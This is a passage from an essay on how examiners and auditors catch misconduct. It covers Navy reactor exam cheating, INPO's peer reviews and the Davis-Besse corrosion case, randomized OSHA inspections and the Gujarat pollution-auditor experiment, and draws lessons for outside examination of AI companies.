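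An instructor candidate exposed the ring in February 2014 by telling his superiors that somebody had offered him the answers, as the Los Angeles Times' *Navy investigating a cheating scandal of its own* (2014) reports. He had hesitated because he thought the cheating was widespread. Then he saw news reports about Air Force officers who had cheated on exams at a missile base in Montana. According to the Navy's investigators, the coverage made him worried enough about being caught to break with the group.

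*34 Sailors Expelled After Naval Reactors Cheating Investigation* (Bradley, 2014) reports that investigators held more than 950 interviews with over 800 people and initially implicated 78 sailors. The Navy expelled 34 and suspended the punishment of two others who had played a minimal part. Admiral John Richardson, who had succeeded Donald as director, cleared another 32. The remaining ten, whom he considered the ringleaders, were still under criminal investigation in August 2014. Richardson also gave one officer a verbal warning for poor oversight of the exams.

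Investigators also found that 32 people aboard the training ship had known about the scheme. Seven said they kept quiet because they feared repercussions. Richardson concluded that the cheating had not spread beyond this unit, and that its small size helped keep it hidden. The Navy then tightened control over access to the exams. Richardson said he was also strengthening ethics training and trying to reduce the pressure on instructors.

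### Whether examinations encourage cheating

Examinations can teach people to pass them and to hide what would make them fail. In *The Culture Problem Surfaces from the Deep* (U.S. Naval Institute, 2010), Brownfield writes that he needed five attempts to pass his "basic" qualification exam on Hartford. He says senior members of the crew falsified his scores without telling him because they did not want attention from headquarters. The exam had correctly shown that a new officer was struggling with the material, but the false scores hid this.

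Brownfield also argues that the exam was much harder than anything the work required. The other former officers blamed commanders who competed to show their crews' proficiency by making the tests harder. A sailor who thinks a test has nothing to do with his job will probably feel less guilty about cheating on it.

John Fischer, a former officer who helped oversee exams, defended their difficulty. He said the Navy designs them to produce a certain number of failures, which show where a crew needs to improve. This is a good use of a test, but it works only if people can fail without serious consequences. In practice, low scores could lower the whole crew's rating or get a sailor removed from his submarine.

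The objection explains less about the skipped water tests on Hampton, because those sailors were avoiding daily work that didn't affect any exam mark. People hide bad news from anyone likely to punish them for it, not only from examiners. On the submarine USS Scranton, some sailors thought it better to keep their captain unaware of problems than to risk his anger, according to Navy Times' *The worst command* (2022).

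The Navy's Charleston investigation concluded that exam security and personal integrity were not enough, and that the Navy also needed "measures to discourage the motivation to cheat". It recommended several layers of protection, including changing the questions and making the exams less predictable. This fits what the accused told Richardson when he met each of them individually. They commonly said they had seen little risk of getting caught and that the work put them under stress.

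The reply concedes a good part of the objection, that the conditions around an exam can push people towards cheating, but it does not go far enough. Less stress and more ethics training would not change the consequences of a bad mark for a sailor or his captain, which were the reason for the false scores on Hartford. Abolishing the exams would be worse, because without them nobody would have learned that Brownfield was struggling. A better remedy is to make the test match the job and to treat a first failure as a reason for more training.

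### Which methods still work

Examiners can catch invented log entries by reading the records suspiciously rather than taking them at face value, which is how the Hampton fraud came to light. They can compare a log with something its author did not control, such as how much of a testing chemical the ship has used. Computers automatically generate many of an AI company's records, so its staff would find an access log harder to fake than a water test. But they could falsely record that somebody had reviewed a model before release as easily as Hampton's sailors faked their logs.

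Written tests and drills are nearly useless for catching a sailor who skips water tests and makes up the results. He may know how to do the test, so he would answer the questions correctly and perform well in an emergency. Even an unannounced observation could miss the fraud, because he can do the test properly while someone is watching. The observer would do better to have the crew take a fresh sample and compare the result with the last month of log entries.

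Leaked answers invalidate written tests and every record based on their results. They are much less useful in an oral exam, where the examiner can ask a follow-up question, or in a drill, where the sailor has to act. The Navy pointed to these other checks after both scandals. In the Memphis case, its spokesman said commanders also judged crews by observation, drills and oral exams. Richardson told reporters in 2014 that reactor operators also had to pass an oral exam and stand a supervised watch. He said there was "never any question" that the Charleston reactors were operating safely.

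He may have been right, but the instructors went through these other checks for seven years and nobody suspected that their written marks were false. Perhaps they knew the work well and cheated only to save time, or perhaps the oral exams and supervised watches were too easy to reveal what they didn't know. The Navy could find out by giving the same people a new written test and comparing the marks. Some of the ship's officers also see the list of drills in advance and could warn the men on watch.

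False scores like Brownfield's are the easiest to expose. They corrupt only the record, so outsiders who ask their own questions will soon find the person who can't answer them. In all three of the Navy's cases, the exams people cheated on were run by their own ship or site, so examiners have good reason to set their own test rather than only read earlier results.

Interviews are harder to judge. At Charleston they revealed the scale of the cheating, but only after one man came forward. Until then, at least 32 people had kept the secret. Investigators still could not find out who had stolen the file. Of the four people they thought might know, three denied involvement and the fourth asked for a lawyer. Private interviews give worried staff a chance to talk to an examiner, but staff also need a reason to believe that talking is safer than staying silent.

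## Peer evaluation of civilian nuclear plants after Three Mile Island

In 1979, after a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania overheated and part of its fuel melted, the companies that run America's civilian reactors created an examiner and agreed to let it into their plants. Naval examiners all work for one service, and one director sets their standard. The civilian companies have no common superior, so to get a similar examiner they had to set one up themselves.

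The new body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), is a non-profit organisation funded by the companies. Its board consists of chief executives of the companies it examines and INPO's own head. INPO describes its work in the *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) published in May 2026. INPO says there that every organisation licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has kept up its membership.

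The companies acted largely out of self-interest. Another accident anywhere could have turned the public against every plant and brought much tighter federal regulation. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other* because each company's future depended on how carefully the others ran their reactors.

Electricity companies also had little to lose by cooperating. In 1979 most American ones had a local monopoly, so a company in Ohio lost no customers by teaching one in Georgia how to prevent a leak. AI companies sell to the same customers and would give up more by sharing. INPO says its members still exchange operating experience where they now compete, but they started doing so before they were competitors.

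### Naval people and methods

Soon after the accident, the NRC's commissioners asked their staff how the training of civilian operators compared with the Navy's. In *Comparison of the Navy and NRC/Industry Training and Requalification Programs*, Denton (1979) replied that the commission's inspections resembled the Navy's safeguards examinations, except that NRC inspectors did not watch crews handle drills on the plant. Civilian operators rehearsed emergencies by talking through the procedure at the control board, and many also trained on simulators. The Navy qualified every enlisted man in his speciality, whereas the NRC licensed only the people at the controls and their supervisors. The commission also let companies choose their own operators and offered only guidance.

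INPO's first head, Eugene Wilkinson, was a retired vice admiral who had been the first captain of USS Nautilus, the first nuclear-powered submarine. In Rees's account, he and other veterans of Rickover's programme brought its habits to an industry that had often run reactors much like coal-fired plants. The naval connection has lasted. Jeff Place, who leads INPO's work with the companies, began as an enlisted machinist on nuclear submarines, according to Gallier's (2026) interview, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*.

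INPO could copy the Navy's methods more easily than its authority. Rickover could end a captain's career, while INPO cannot dismiss anyone or take away a licence. It needs the chief executives to care about its opinion, and much of its procedure seems intended to ensure that they do.

### How INPO evaluates a plant

Each plant now receives a visit about every two years. Full peer reviews follow the rules of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, which the industry founded after the Chernobyl accident, and have usually involved a team of 18 to 25 people. About midway between full reviews, INPO makes a smaller visit with a basic team of four, adding people if the plant has been performing badly.

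The evaluators study the plant's data beforehand and observe work at a busy time, such as a shutdown for refuelling. They talk to staff and examine areas including operations, maintenance, engineering, chemistry, radiation protection, training and fire protection. They compare what they find with written standards that INPO prepares with its members, and these standards are often stricter than the law.

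Evaluators also watch control-room crews handle emergencies in a simulator, where they can stage failures too dangerous to attempt on a real reactor and give every crew the same failure. However, these exercises mainly test the people in the control room. Evaluators learn less from them about whether a technician elsewhere in the plant could find the right valve in the dark.

INPO has about 305 permanent employees and a budget of about $110 million. Companies also lend it staff for 18 to 24 months at a time, who make up about a third of its technical staff. It expected about 650 more people from the industry to join it on short assignments in 2025. Both groups know from daily work what a well-run shift looks like, and can take good ideas back to their employers. But an evaluator from one plant may later face colleagues of the people he has criticised, which could tempt him to be lenient.

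When a plant's performance falls short, INPO records the gap and its causes as an "area for improvement", which it expects the plant to correct. INPO also gives the plant an overall grade from 1 (best) to 5. The company's chief executive hears the results at an exit meeting, and often some of the team's hunches too. INPO describes these comments as subjective and often intuitive, and hopes they will help the company deal with a problem before performance suffers. Few examiners would share hunches if they expected them to be published.

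A bad grade has two main consequences. Rees describes annual meetings at which INPO's head showed chief executives one another's results, with the companies named. Even executives who cared little about a technical report did not want to look incompetent in front of their peers. The grade also affects what the company pays for insurance, because INPO sends its evaluation reports to Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the companies jointly own. This insurer is unusually well placed to use the reports because it has a financial interest in their accuracy and does not need them to be public.

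If a company still does nothing, INPO's head can go to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership.

INPO also evaluates each company's head office every six years, with a follow-up about midway between evaluations. Place told Gallier that the NRC doesn't typically examine corporate performance. Head-office evaluations may suit AI companies especially well, since executives, not the engineers on duty, usually decide when to release a model.

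### Resident inspectors and the power of the law

The NRC stations resident inspectors at the plants. They work there daily, attend meetings, read the plant's problem reports and can walk into the control room. Specialists from the NRC's regional offices also visit. If inspectors or specialists find that a company has broken the rules, the NRC can fine it or order it to shut the reactor down.

NRC inspectors check whether a plant complies with federal rules, while INPO's evaluators judge how far it falls short of excellence. INPO tells a company about any problem that the company is legally required to report. If the company does not report a violation, INPO makes sure the NRC learns of it. NRC staff may observe an evaluation if the company agrees.

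Training is where INPO's judgements are most closely tied to the law. INPO evaluates training programmes, and a separate accrediting board decides every six years whether to renew their accreditation. The board uses a panel of five for each decision, three of whom come from outside the nuclear utilities. The NRC accepts this accreditation as a way of meeting its training rule and checks the process every year.

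A case Rees studied suggests how much INPO needs the regulator. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the company that ran it did not respond adequately. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then condemned the company's management to its board, and the two top executives soon left. INPO's evaluators had found the right problem well before the shutdown, but their pressure seems to have worked only after the NRC closed the plant.

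### Whether INPO made the plants safer

INPO says unplanned and extended shutdowns have become much less frequent and safety systems more reliable. The median plant is now available to produce over 93% of its maximum output. There have been setbacks. For example, sudden shutdowns increased in late 2023 and early 2024 after two years at record lows.

Few people doubt that the plants run much better than they did in 1979. But every operator belongs to INPO, so, as in the Navy, there is no unexamined group for comparison. The NRC also changed its rules after Three Mile Island, and operators gained decades of experience. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* (2020), published by the industry's own trade association, NEI, attributes the improvement to the companies' safety culture, a strong regulator, INPO and the NRC's greater attention to risk. Place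 says the companies' own teams deserve most of the credit.

Another explanation is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down, so its owner has good reason to prevent breakdowns even if nobody inspects it. The economists Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram studied the sale of almost half of America's reactors to companies that sold power in competitive markets. In *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012), they associated deregulation and the resulting mergers with a 10% rise in operating performance, mainly because the reactors spent less time shut down. INPO was examining plants both before and after the sales, so its examinations cannot easily account for that improvement.

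Time spent running is also an imperfect measure of safety. Avoiding sudden shutdowns is generally good because they put stress on a plant, but a company can also keep its reactor running by putting off an inspection it ought to make.

### The hole at Davis-Besse

FirstEnergy, the owner of the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, did this in 2001. The plant's reactor sits inside a steel vessel, and metal nozzles pass through the vessel's removable lid, called the head. The cooling water contains boron, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks, water seeps out and boils away, leaving boric acid behind. The dry crystals do little harm, but a wet solution of the acid can eat through the steel.

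In early 2001, inspections at the Oconee plant in South Carolina found cracks running around nozzles, which could eventually make a nozzle break off. The NRC asked plants at high risk, including Davis-Besse, to inspect their nozzles by the end of the year. FirstEnergy wanted to wait for Davis-Besse's refuelling shutdown in the spring. The commission began preparing an order to close the plant, then accepted a compromise that let it run until 16 February 2002 with extra precautions.

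On 5 March, one of the cracked nozzles tipped sideways after workers had repaired it. They looked around it and found a cavity that went all the way through more than six inches of steel. Only a thin stainless-steel lining, not designed to hold pressure, was containing the reactor's pressurized water. If the lining had burst, cooling water would have poured out of the reactor.

The damage had taken years. Nuclear Engineering International, a trade magazine, reported that an NRC team found evidence of corrosion dating back to at least 1998. If INPO kept to its schedule, its evaluators came at least once while the head was corroding. Tests of leaking nozzles had shown that the acid could remove about four inches of steel a year. At that rate it would eat through the head in about 20 months, less than the usual time between two INPO visits.

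### What the NRC and INPO had seen

The NRC had a good deal of evidence. GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the resident inspector had seen a picture of rust and boric acid on the head in 2000. Filters at the plant had clogged with rust, according to Ideastream Public Media's *davis besse documentary* (2002). Rough notes in the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that the senior resident inspector knew about leaks from joints above the head. Neither resident inspector had received training on boric acid or watched the plant's videos of the head.

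Acid was already known to be leaking from the joints, so the crust of it on the head did not seem to need another source. Someone would have had to clean the head completely to check whether the steel underneath was sound. The NRC required a programme to remove and assess such deposits, but FirstEnergy did not carry it out properly. An examiner who asked for the video of the last inspection could have seen that the crust was still there, even without knowing how fast the acid corroded steel.

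The NRC does not seem to have been worried about Davis-Besse. David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that often criticises the industry, told Schaefer (2002), in *Lessons Learned From Davis-Besse*, that the commission admitted giving it little attention for several years because it was busy with plants that looked worse. INPO now sends smaller teams to its best performers, which saves effort but means that fewer examiners will visit a plant that has a good reputation and a hidden problem.

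INPO keeps its evaluations confidential, so it is harder to say what its evaluators saw in those years or what grade they gave. A rare public comparison dates from about nine years earlier, in December 1993, when the consumer group Public Citizen compared INPO evaluations with the NRC's ratings for 56 nuclear sites. For Davis-Besse, Public Citizen listed five problems that INPO had found that January, and said the NRC's published rating had omitted three of them and contradicted the other two.

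The NRC's chairman replied to a senator that the two assessments were "in substantial agreement". The NRC (1994) explained that INPO had made one intensive visit of about two weeks, while its own rating summarised 18 months of inspections. The NRC had rated operations as good, and INPO's executive summary had listed only strengths. Some of the five findings were very small. One concerned badges that measure workers' radiation dose, where the two worst errors in almost 200 checks exceeded the recommended limit by 8%.

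INPO also saw poor teamwork and unclear spoken communication among crews in simulated emergencies, a finding that looks more important in hindsight. In April operators mistakenly sent about 13,500 gallons of water from the reactor's cooling system to a storage tank, and NRC inspectors blamed this partly on poor communication among the operators. Simulated emergencies had revealed a weakness that later appeared at the real plant, which is encouraging for the use of drills. But this is one case, and the operators responded very well when a cooling pump stopped that same month.

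The NRC also disclosed in its reply that the supervisor who should have reviewed INPO's report during his visits to the plant had not done so. The resident inspector had read it. Under Commission policy, staff were not normally to cite or follow up INPO's findings unless they raised a significant safety issue, so even a careful reading would have added little to the public record.

### What the reviews blamed

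The NRC's *Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation Lessons-Learned Task Force Report*, finished in September 2002, concluded that the damage was preventable and blamed the NRC as well as the company. According to the report, the NRC, the company and the industry had not learned enough from earlier leaks. The company had not given safety problems at the plant proper attention, and the NRC had not used what it knew when it assessed the plant.

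The commission and the industry had considered this danger in 1993 and agreed that plant staff would notice leaking nozzles during ordinary inspections long before the head was in danger. Some NRC staff later knew that tests had shown much faster corrosion, but the knowledge did not spread. INPO's peers came from an industry that had accepted the same reassuring analysis, so they may have had no more reason than the plant's own staff to be alarmed. Peer examiners are better at noticing what a plant does worse than its neighbours than at noticing a mistake they all make.

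FirstEnergy said its staff knew that a nozzle would eventually crack but expected to hear of a crack at another plant first, because theirs was relatively new. The NRC replied that the company had treated the event as something that "can't happen", according to Nuclear Engineering International. The commission later fined FirstEnergy more than $5 million.

In 2004 GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* criticised the NRC more sharply. It concluded that the commission's oversight had not given an accurate picture of safety at Davis-Besse, and that the decision to let the plant run into 2002 lacked credibility. The commission had the power to close the reactor and had started the paperwork, but that power was of limited use because the commission did not know how bad the damage was.

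INPO wrote its own report on Davis-Besse for its members, and somebody leaked it to the New York Times in November 2002. According to Schaefer, INPO had told members that the root cause was putting production ahead of safety, and that this might be a wider problem in the industry. INPO had given its members a blunter warning than it was willing to give the public, and its spokesman would not discuss the details even after the report was published in the press. In 2003, INPO started visiting plants to look specifically for leaks and boric acid corrosion.

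### Candour and secrecy

INPO says it needs confidentiality because its evaluators depend on frank conversations. A manager who expects his words to appear in a lawsuit or a newspaper will probably consult a lawyer before describing his plant's weaknesses. INPO therefore forbids members to share its reports with outsiders. It also expects them not to use the information to gain an advantage over one another, and to avoid using INPO documents in litigation.

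The courts have largely accepted that INPO's reports can stay confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court ruled against a Public Citizen project that wanted INPO reports from the NRC's files. INPO had given them to the commission voluntarily, and the court held that the government could withhold such material if its owner would not normally make it public.

Keeping INPO's reports secret from the public gives a company a reason to be candid, but it gives the company's staff less of one. An operator who admits to skipping a check has more to fear from his plant manager than from a reporter, and INPO sends its report to his company's chief executive.

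Keeping reports secret does not guarantee that they will be blunt, as the list of strengths in the 1993 summary shows. The leaks of 1993 and 2002 do not seem to have wrecked the system. The companies stayed in INPO and kept accepting its visits, though their staff may have chosen their words more carefully afterwards.

The most serious drawback is that outsiders cannot examine INPO's own work. After Davis-Besse, the NRC's task force made 51 recommendations, and the commission's senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. Anyone could read them and ask whether the commission had carried them out. INPO also had evaluators at the plant, but the public has no comparable account of what they missed or why.

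A body like INPO could publish its grades and keep the interviews and detailed findings confidential. Companies would contest every low grade, and examiners might give fewer of them, but customers and legislators could see which plants were falling behind. Outside evaluators at AI companies face similar disputes over what they may publish. The nuclear case suggests that somebody besides the company and its examiner should read the full report. The nuclear plants' insurer already does, and the NRC can, though its access is of little use if the official in charge does not read the reports.

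### INPO and the NRC in 2025 and 2026

The NRC's public ratings now differ very little between plants. It placed 90 of 95 reactors in its top category for 2025 and the other five in the second, according to NucNet, a nuclear news agency. INPO is stricter. Place told Gallier in January 2026 that just under 70% of stations were in the category that needs the least attention, and that the goal was 90% by 2030. The figures are not directly comparable, since INPO counts whole stations and includes some abroad, but INPO apparently sees room for improvement at many plants that the NRC puts in its top category. Its higher standard would explain much of the gap, and examiners may also find it easier to give a low grade in private.

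INPO also wants to halve the number of "consequential events", which it regards as possible precursors to something worse. In January 2025 it wrote that this was "proving to be challenging". A year later Place said progress was very good and the industry had beaten its target every year. Both may be true, since the industry could find the target difficult and still beat it. But INPO doesn't regularly publish figures, so outsiders have only its own two descriptions to rely on.

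In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to revise many of its rules. He also told it to speed up reviews of reactor designs that the Departments of Energy or Defense have already tested (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025, *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD*). By law the commission does not take direction from other agencies or officials, which is meant to keep safety decisions separate from the promotion of nuclear power. Place said INPO's relationship with the commission had not changed and the orders had, if anything, made INPO's work more important.

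New companies may be a harder test for INPO. In August 2025 the Department of Energy announced that it would work to authorise 11 reactor projects by ten new companies outside the NRC's normal licensing process. As of January 2026, INPO had not decided what role it would play at such reactors. Some developers are protective of their designs, so INPO was preparing nondisclosure agreements that would allow it to talk to them. It had hardly communicated with others, many of whom were working on very small reactors. These firms must satisfy investors and compete with rivals, so they are more like AI companies than the monopolies that founded INPO were.

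## Two field experiments on inspectors and auditors

The safety records of Naval Reactors and INPO cannot show the effect of inspection alone. To measure that, researchers need to compare workplaces chosen at random for inspection with similar ones that were not inspected. Researchers found or arranged such comparisons for safety inspectors in California and pollution auditors in Gujarat, India.

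### Random safety inspections in California

Since the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), America's workplace safety regulator, was created, people have argued about whether its inspections prevent injuries or only destroy jobs. Comparing inspected workplaces with uninspected ones does not settle the matter, because inspectors often go where somebody has just been hurt or has complained. The workplaces they visit therefore tend to be more dangerous, which can make inspections look harmful. Inspections can also look more helpful than they are, because a factory that has had an unusually bad year will probably have a better one next, whether or not an inspector comes.

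Between 1996 and 2006, California's own regulator, Cal/OSHA, picked some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection, which made a fairer comparison possible. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 that Cal/OSHA had not picked. They matched each workplace with one in the same industry and region, and where several matches were available they chose the one with the closest number of employees. They then looked at how injuries changed in each group. A recession or a change in the law should affect both groups about equally, so the inspections are the likely cause of any difference that appears after them.

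The researchers counted injuries using claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees, because an inspection does not change anybody's reasons for recording a claim. They did not rely on the injury logs that employers keep for OSHA. Inspectors often find these logs incomplete and make the firm keep them properly, so recorded injuries can rise when real ones have not. In an extreme example from Levine's (2012) testimony to Congress under the same title, OSHA fined a few large plants millions of dollars for poor records in the late 1980s, and the injury rates reported by very large manufacturing plants then more than doubled.

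Injuries fell by 9.4% compared with the control group, and the cost of injuries fell by 26%. The paper gives 95% confidence intervals of −0.177 to −0.021 for injuries and −0.513 to −0.083 for cost. These appear to be logarithms, since their midpoints match the 9.4% and 26% falls only if read that way. Converted to percentages, the intervals are falls of 2% to 16% in injuries and 8% to 40% in their cost. The improvement lasted at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied.

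They found no sign that the inspections had reduced employment or sales. Employment was 2.7% higher at the inspected firms than at the controls (interval −0.5% to 5.8%), payroll was 0.5% higher (−2% to 3%) and sales were 0.2% higher (−8.4% to 8.8%). About 4.4% of the inspected firms had disappeared by 2006, against 5.6% of the controls. These results are good evidence against large job losses, but the sales estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of several per cent.

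Levine told Congress that this was a randomised controlled trial, the "gold standard" of evaluation. The US Department of Labor reviewed the paper and classed the study as nonexperimental, with "moderate" evidence. The researchers did not have the list from which Cal/OSHA had drawn its names, so they had to build a control group from firms that had not been inspected. Some of those firms may have been randomly picked but never visited, because inspectors had some discretion. The department accepted that the two groups had similar injury trends beforehand. Its classification seems to be right, because only the inspected firms were chosen at random.

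### A federal lottery and other later studies

The same three researchers next studied OSHA's Site-Specific Targeting programme, a federal programme that covered some of the country's most hazardous workplaces. OSHA had too few inspectors to visit them all, so for many it decided by lottery whether to inspect. The study was cheap because the researchers could use records that government agencies already kept. AISP's *A Low-Cost RCT of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* (2014), a summary of the plan, put the cost at about $153,000.

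The result was weaker than California's. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the foundation that supported the research, covers 13,251 workplaces that entered the lottery between 2001 and 2010. Those chosen had 3% fewer injuries serious enough to keep somebody off work, averaged over the year of the inspection and the next three. If inspections did nothing, chance would still produce a difference this large about 7% of the time, so the result just missed the usual 5% threshold. Any real effect would also look smaller than it was, because about a fifth of the chosen workplaces were not inspected in those four years, and 24% of those not chosen in a given year were inspected within the next three years.

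*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) reports that each inspection reduced serious injuries by 9%, or 2.4 injuries over five years. This figure covers a longer period and describes workplaces that inspectors actually visited, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier estimate of 3%. But the researchers had committed in advance to the analysis that produced the 3% figure, so their later choices could not have influenced it.

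Li and Singleton (2017), in *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety*, studied the same federal programme with a different method. OSHA put workplaces with injury rates above a certain cutoff on its priority list, so a workplace just above the cutoff was much more likely to be inspected than a nearly identical one just below it. By comparing the two, they estimated that an inspection prevented about 1.6 injuries a year per 100 full-time workers, a fall of about 20%, counting only injuries that led to lost days, restricted work or a transfer. The effect was less evident on other measures. They also mention a 2016 report by Summit Consulting, which applied a similar method to data collected in a single year and found only small, statistically insignificant effects. Li and Singleton found much the same when they limited their own data to that year, so the 20% figure is not very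 secure.

A broader review found a larger effect. *Scoping review on the effect of labour inspections* (Schubert, Bolm-Audorff and colleagues, 2026) pooled studies from Europe and North America and found that inspected workplaces had a 25% lower risk of injury, with an interval from 3% to 43%. Much of this evidence comes from comparisons without random selection, so it may include improvements that would have happened without inspections. Results for compensation claims were mixed, and the one randomised trial the review describes found no significant effect on sick leave. Safety inspections probably prevent injuries, but the studies that used random selection suggest a reduction below 10%.

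Even a small reduction may be worth having. Levine estimated, with many assumptions, that a Californian inspection saved about $230,000 in medical costs and lost earnings over five years, while a federal inspection cost OSHA about $3,400. His estimate leaves out firms' compliance costs. Li and Singleton thought the costs of inspection and compliance offset the gains in the workplaces they studied.

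### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A private auditor usually depends on the firm he audits for his next job, unlike a government inspector. In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat ordered industrial plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures the plant's pollution and reports to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

Under the scheme, an audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the board could disqualify a firm that filed false reports. Even so, the regulator, the plants and the auditors all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, well below the cost of taking and analysing the required samples, so auditors were probably not taking all of them.

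*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment conducted with the board at 473 plants, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a reformed system and left the others to hire their own auditors as before.

Under the reformed system, the researchers chose each plant's auditor at random. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to do the work properly and make a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, measured by these repeat readings. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate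 quarter 35,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants under the old system, without warning the auditors. This gave the researchers two readings of the same pipe or chimney, taken close together, one of them by someone with no reason to favour the plant. The difference between the readings shows how much the auditor was misreporting. Because the plants that got the reforms were chosen at random, a smaller difference at those plants was very probably due to the reforms.

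Auditors under the old system had been inventing numbers. For airborne particles, they reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while repeat readings showed 59% over it. They also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, where the colleges found 19%. A reading just under the limit passes without attracting attention. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant. The reforms cut such false reports by about 80%.

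In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when it had been assigned to a plant than when the plant had hired it, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at the plants. On average, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the reformed system (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). Most of the difference was in water pollution, which was 0.30 standard deviations lower. The difference in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. The overall difference depends partly on several very dirty plants in the control group. It shrank to 0.11 when the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, although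 they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose, because better auditing reduced pollution mainly at the dirtiest plants, which the board was most likely to punish if auditors reported honestly. When the board found a plant at more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off the electricity or water in over 70% of cases, compared with fewer than 10% when a plant was only slightly over.

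Duflo and colleagues tested the reforms only as a package, so the separate effect of each is unknown. When accuracy pay began in the second year, the pollution that auditors reported at the reformed plants rose by about 0.26 standard deviations, which suggests that accuracy pay mattered. But every reformed plant got it at once, so something else that changed at the same time could explain the rise. The researchers argue that the reforms depend on one another. If nobody repeats the readings, an auditor on a generous flat fee can still take a bribe, and repeat readings are a weak deterrent while plants can choose a lenient auditor. They also warn that the effect might fade after two years, for example if the people repeating the readings began to collude with the auditors.

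### More inspections with little effect

Alongside the audit reform, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a simpler experiment with the same regulator, reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They doubled the rate of government inspections at one group of plants and assigned the extra visits at random. Compliance rose only slightly.

Duflo and colleagues think the extra visits went to the wrong places. When the board chooses which plants to inspect, half get less than one inspection a year, while those it expects to be the dirtiest may get ten. In a 2014 version of the paper, they estimated that the average inspection in the group with extra visits cost plants about half as much as an ordinary one, because random visits were less likely to reach extreme polluters. In the final version, they used a model to estimate that inspections chosen by the board reduced pollution three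 times as much as the same number of random ones would have.

The federal study in the United States reached a similar conclusion. Johnson and colleagues calculated that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by sending its inspectors where a statistical model predicted they would do the most good. Random visits are the best way to learn what inspection achieves, and they are hard for the inspected organization to prepare for, but an examiner who relied on them alone would waste much of his time.

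The board's own knowledge was also poor, and the team concluded that better monitoring would reduce pollution. This fits the audit experiment. The board already inspected and punished plants, and it seems to have gained more from honest readings than from extra visits.

### Applying the results to AI companies

OSHA is responsible for about 8 million workplaces and can visit fewer than 1% of them, according to Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024), a blog post. There are only a few leading AI companies, so an examiner could visit all of them every year and would not need to choose among them by lottery. Random selection would be more useful inside each company. The examiner could randomly choose which releases to trace, which keys to the model weights to check and which engineers to question, then spend the rest of the visit where trouble seemed most likely.

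The Gujarat experiment is a strong argument against letting an AI company choose and pay its own examiner. Under the old system, auditors already faced rotation and the threat of disqualification, and they still made up their figures. INPO complicates the argument because the companies it examines also fund it, but an electricity company that dislikes its grade cannot hire a more lenient examiner instead. Perhaps the power to replace an examiner does more harm than the source of the money, though the experiment did not separate the two. The same uncertainty applies to evaluators who work inside AI companies.

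Assigning examiners to AI companies at random would be harder than it was in Gujarat, which had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Very few organisations could examine an AI company competently, and each might need months to learn how a company's systems work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assignments of more than a year where auditors need time to learn about each client.

A second team could re-check the examiners' work, as the engineering colleges did. This might be easier for computer records than for pollution, because a saved access log stays the same between visits. Interviews and drills are harder to re-check, since staff who have been through a drill once will do better the second time. Two examiners could instead watch the same drill and write separate accounts. Honest findings would still change little unless someone who read them could penalize a lab for bad ones,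 as the board could penalize a plant by cutting off its electricity.

The experiments are least helpful for rare disasters. Researchers could detect the 9.4% drop in injuries in California because workplace injuries are common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of that size in AI accidents, a researcher would need to see roughly 1,700 accidents among the companies that nobody examined. If there were ten companies, each with one serious accident every ten years, and examiners visited five of them, collecting that evidence would take about 3,400 years. Even if examination halved the accident rate, detecting the effect would take nearly a century.

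Small failures are common enough to count. A company with 200 teams could have outsiders examine half of them, chosen at random, and later compare how many live keys in each half belonged to people who had left. That would show whether examination reduces careless handling of keys, but not whether it makes a catastrophe less likely. The researchers would need a count that the teams did not keep themselves, because examined teams may start recording more of their mistakes. In California, insurance claims provided an independent count, but AI companies have nothing comparable for near misses.

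## The AI incidents of 2026 as failures of operation

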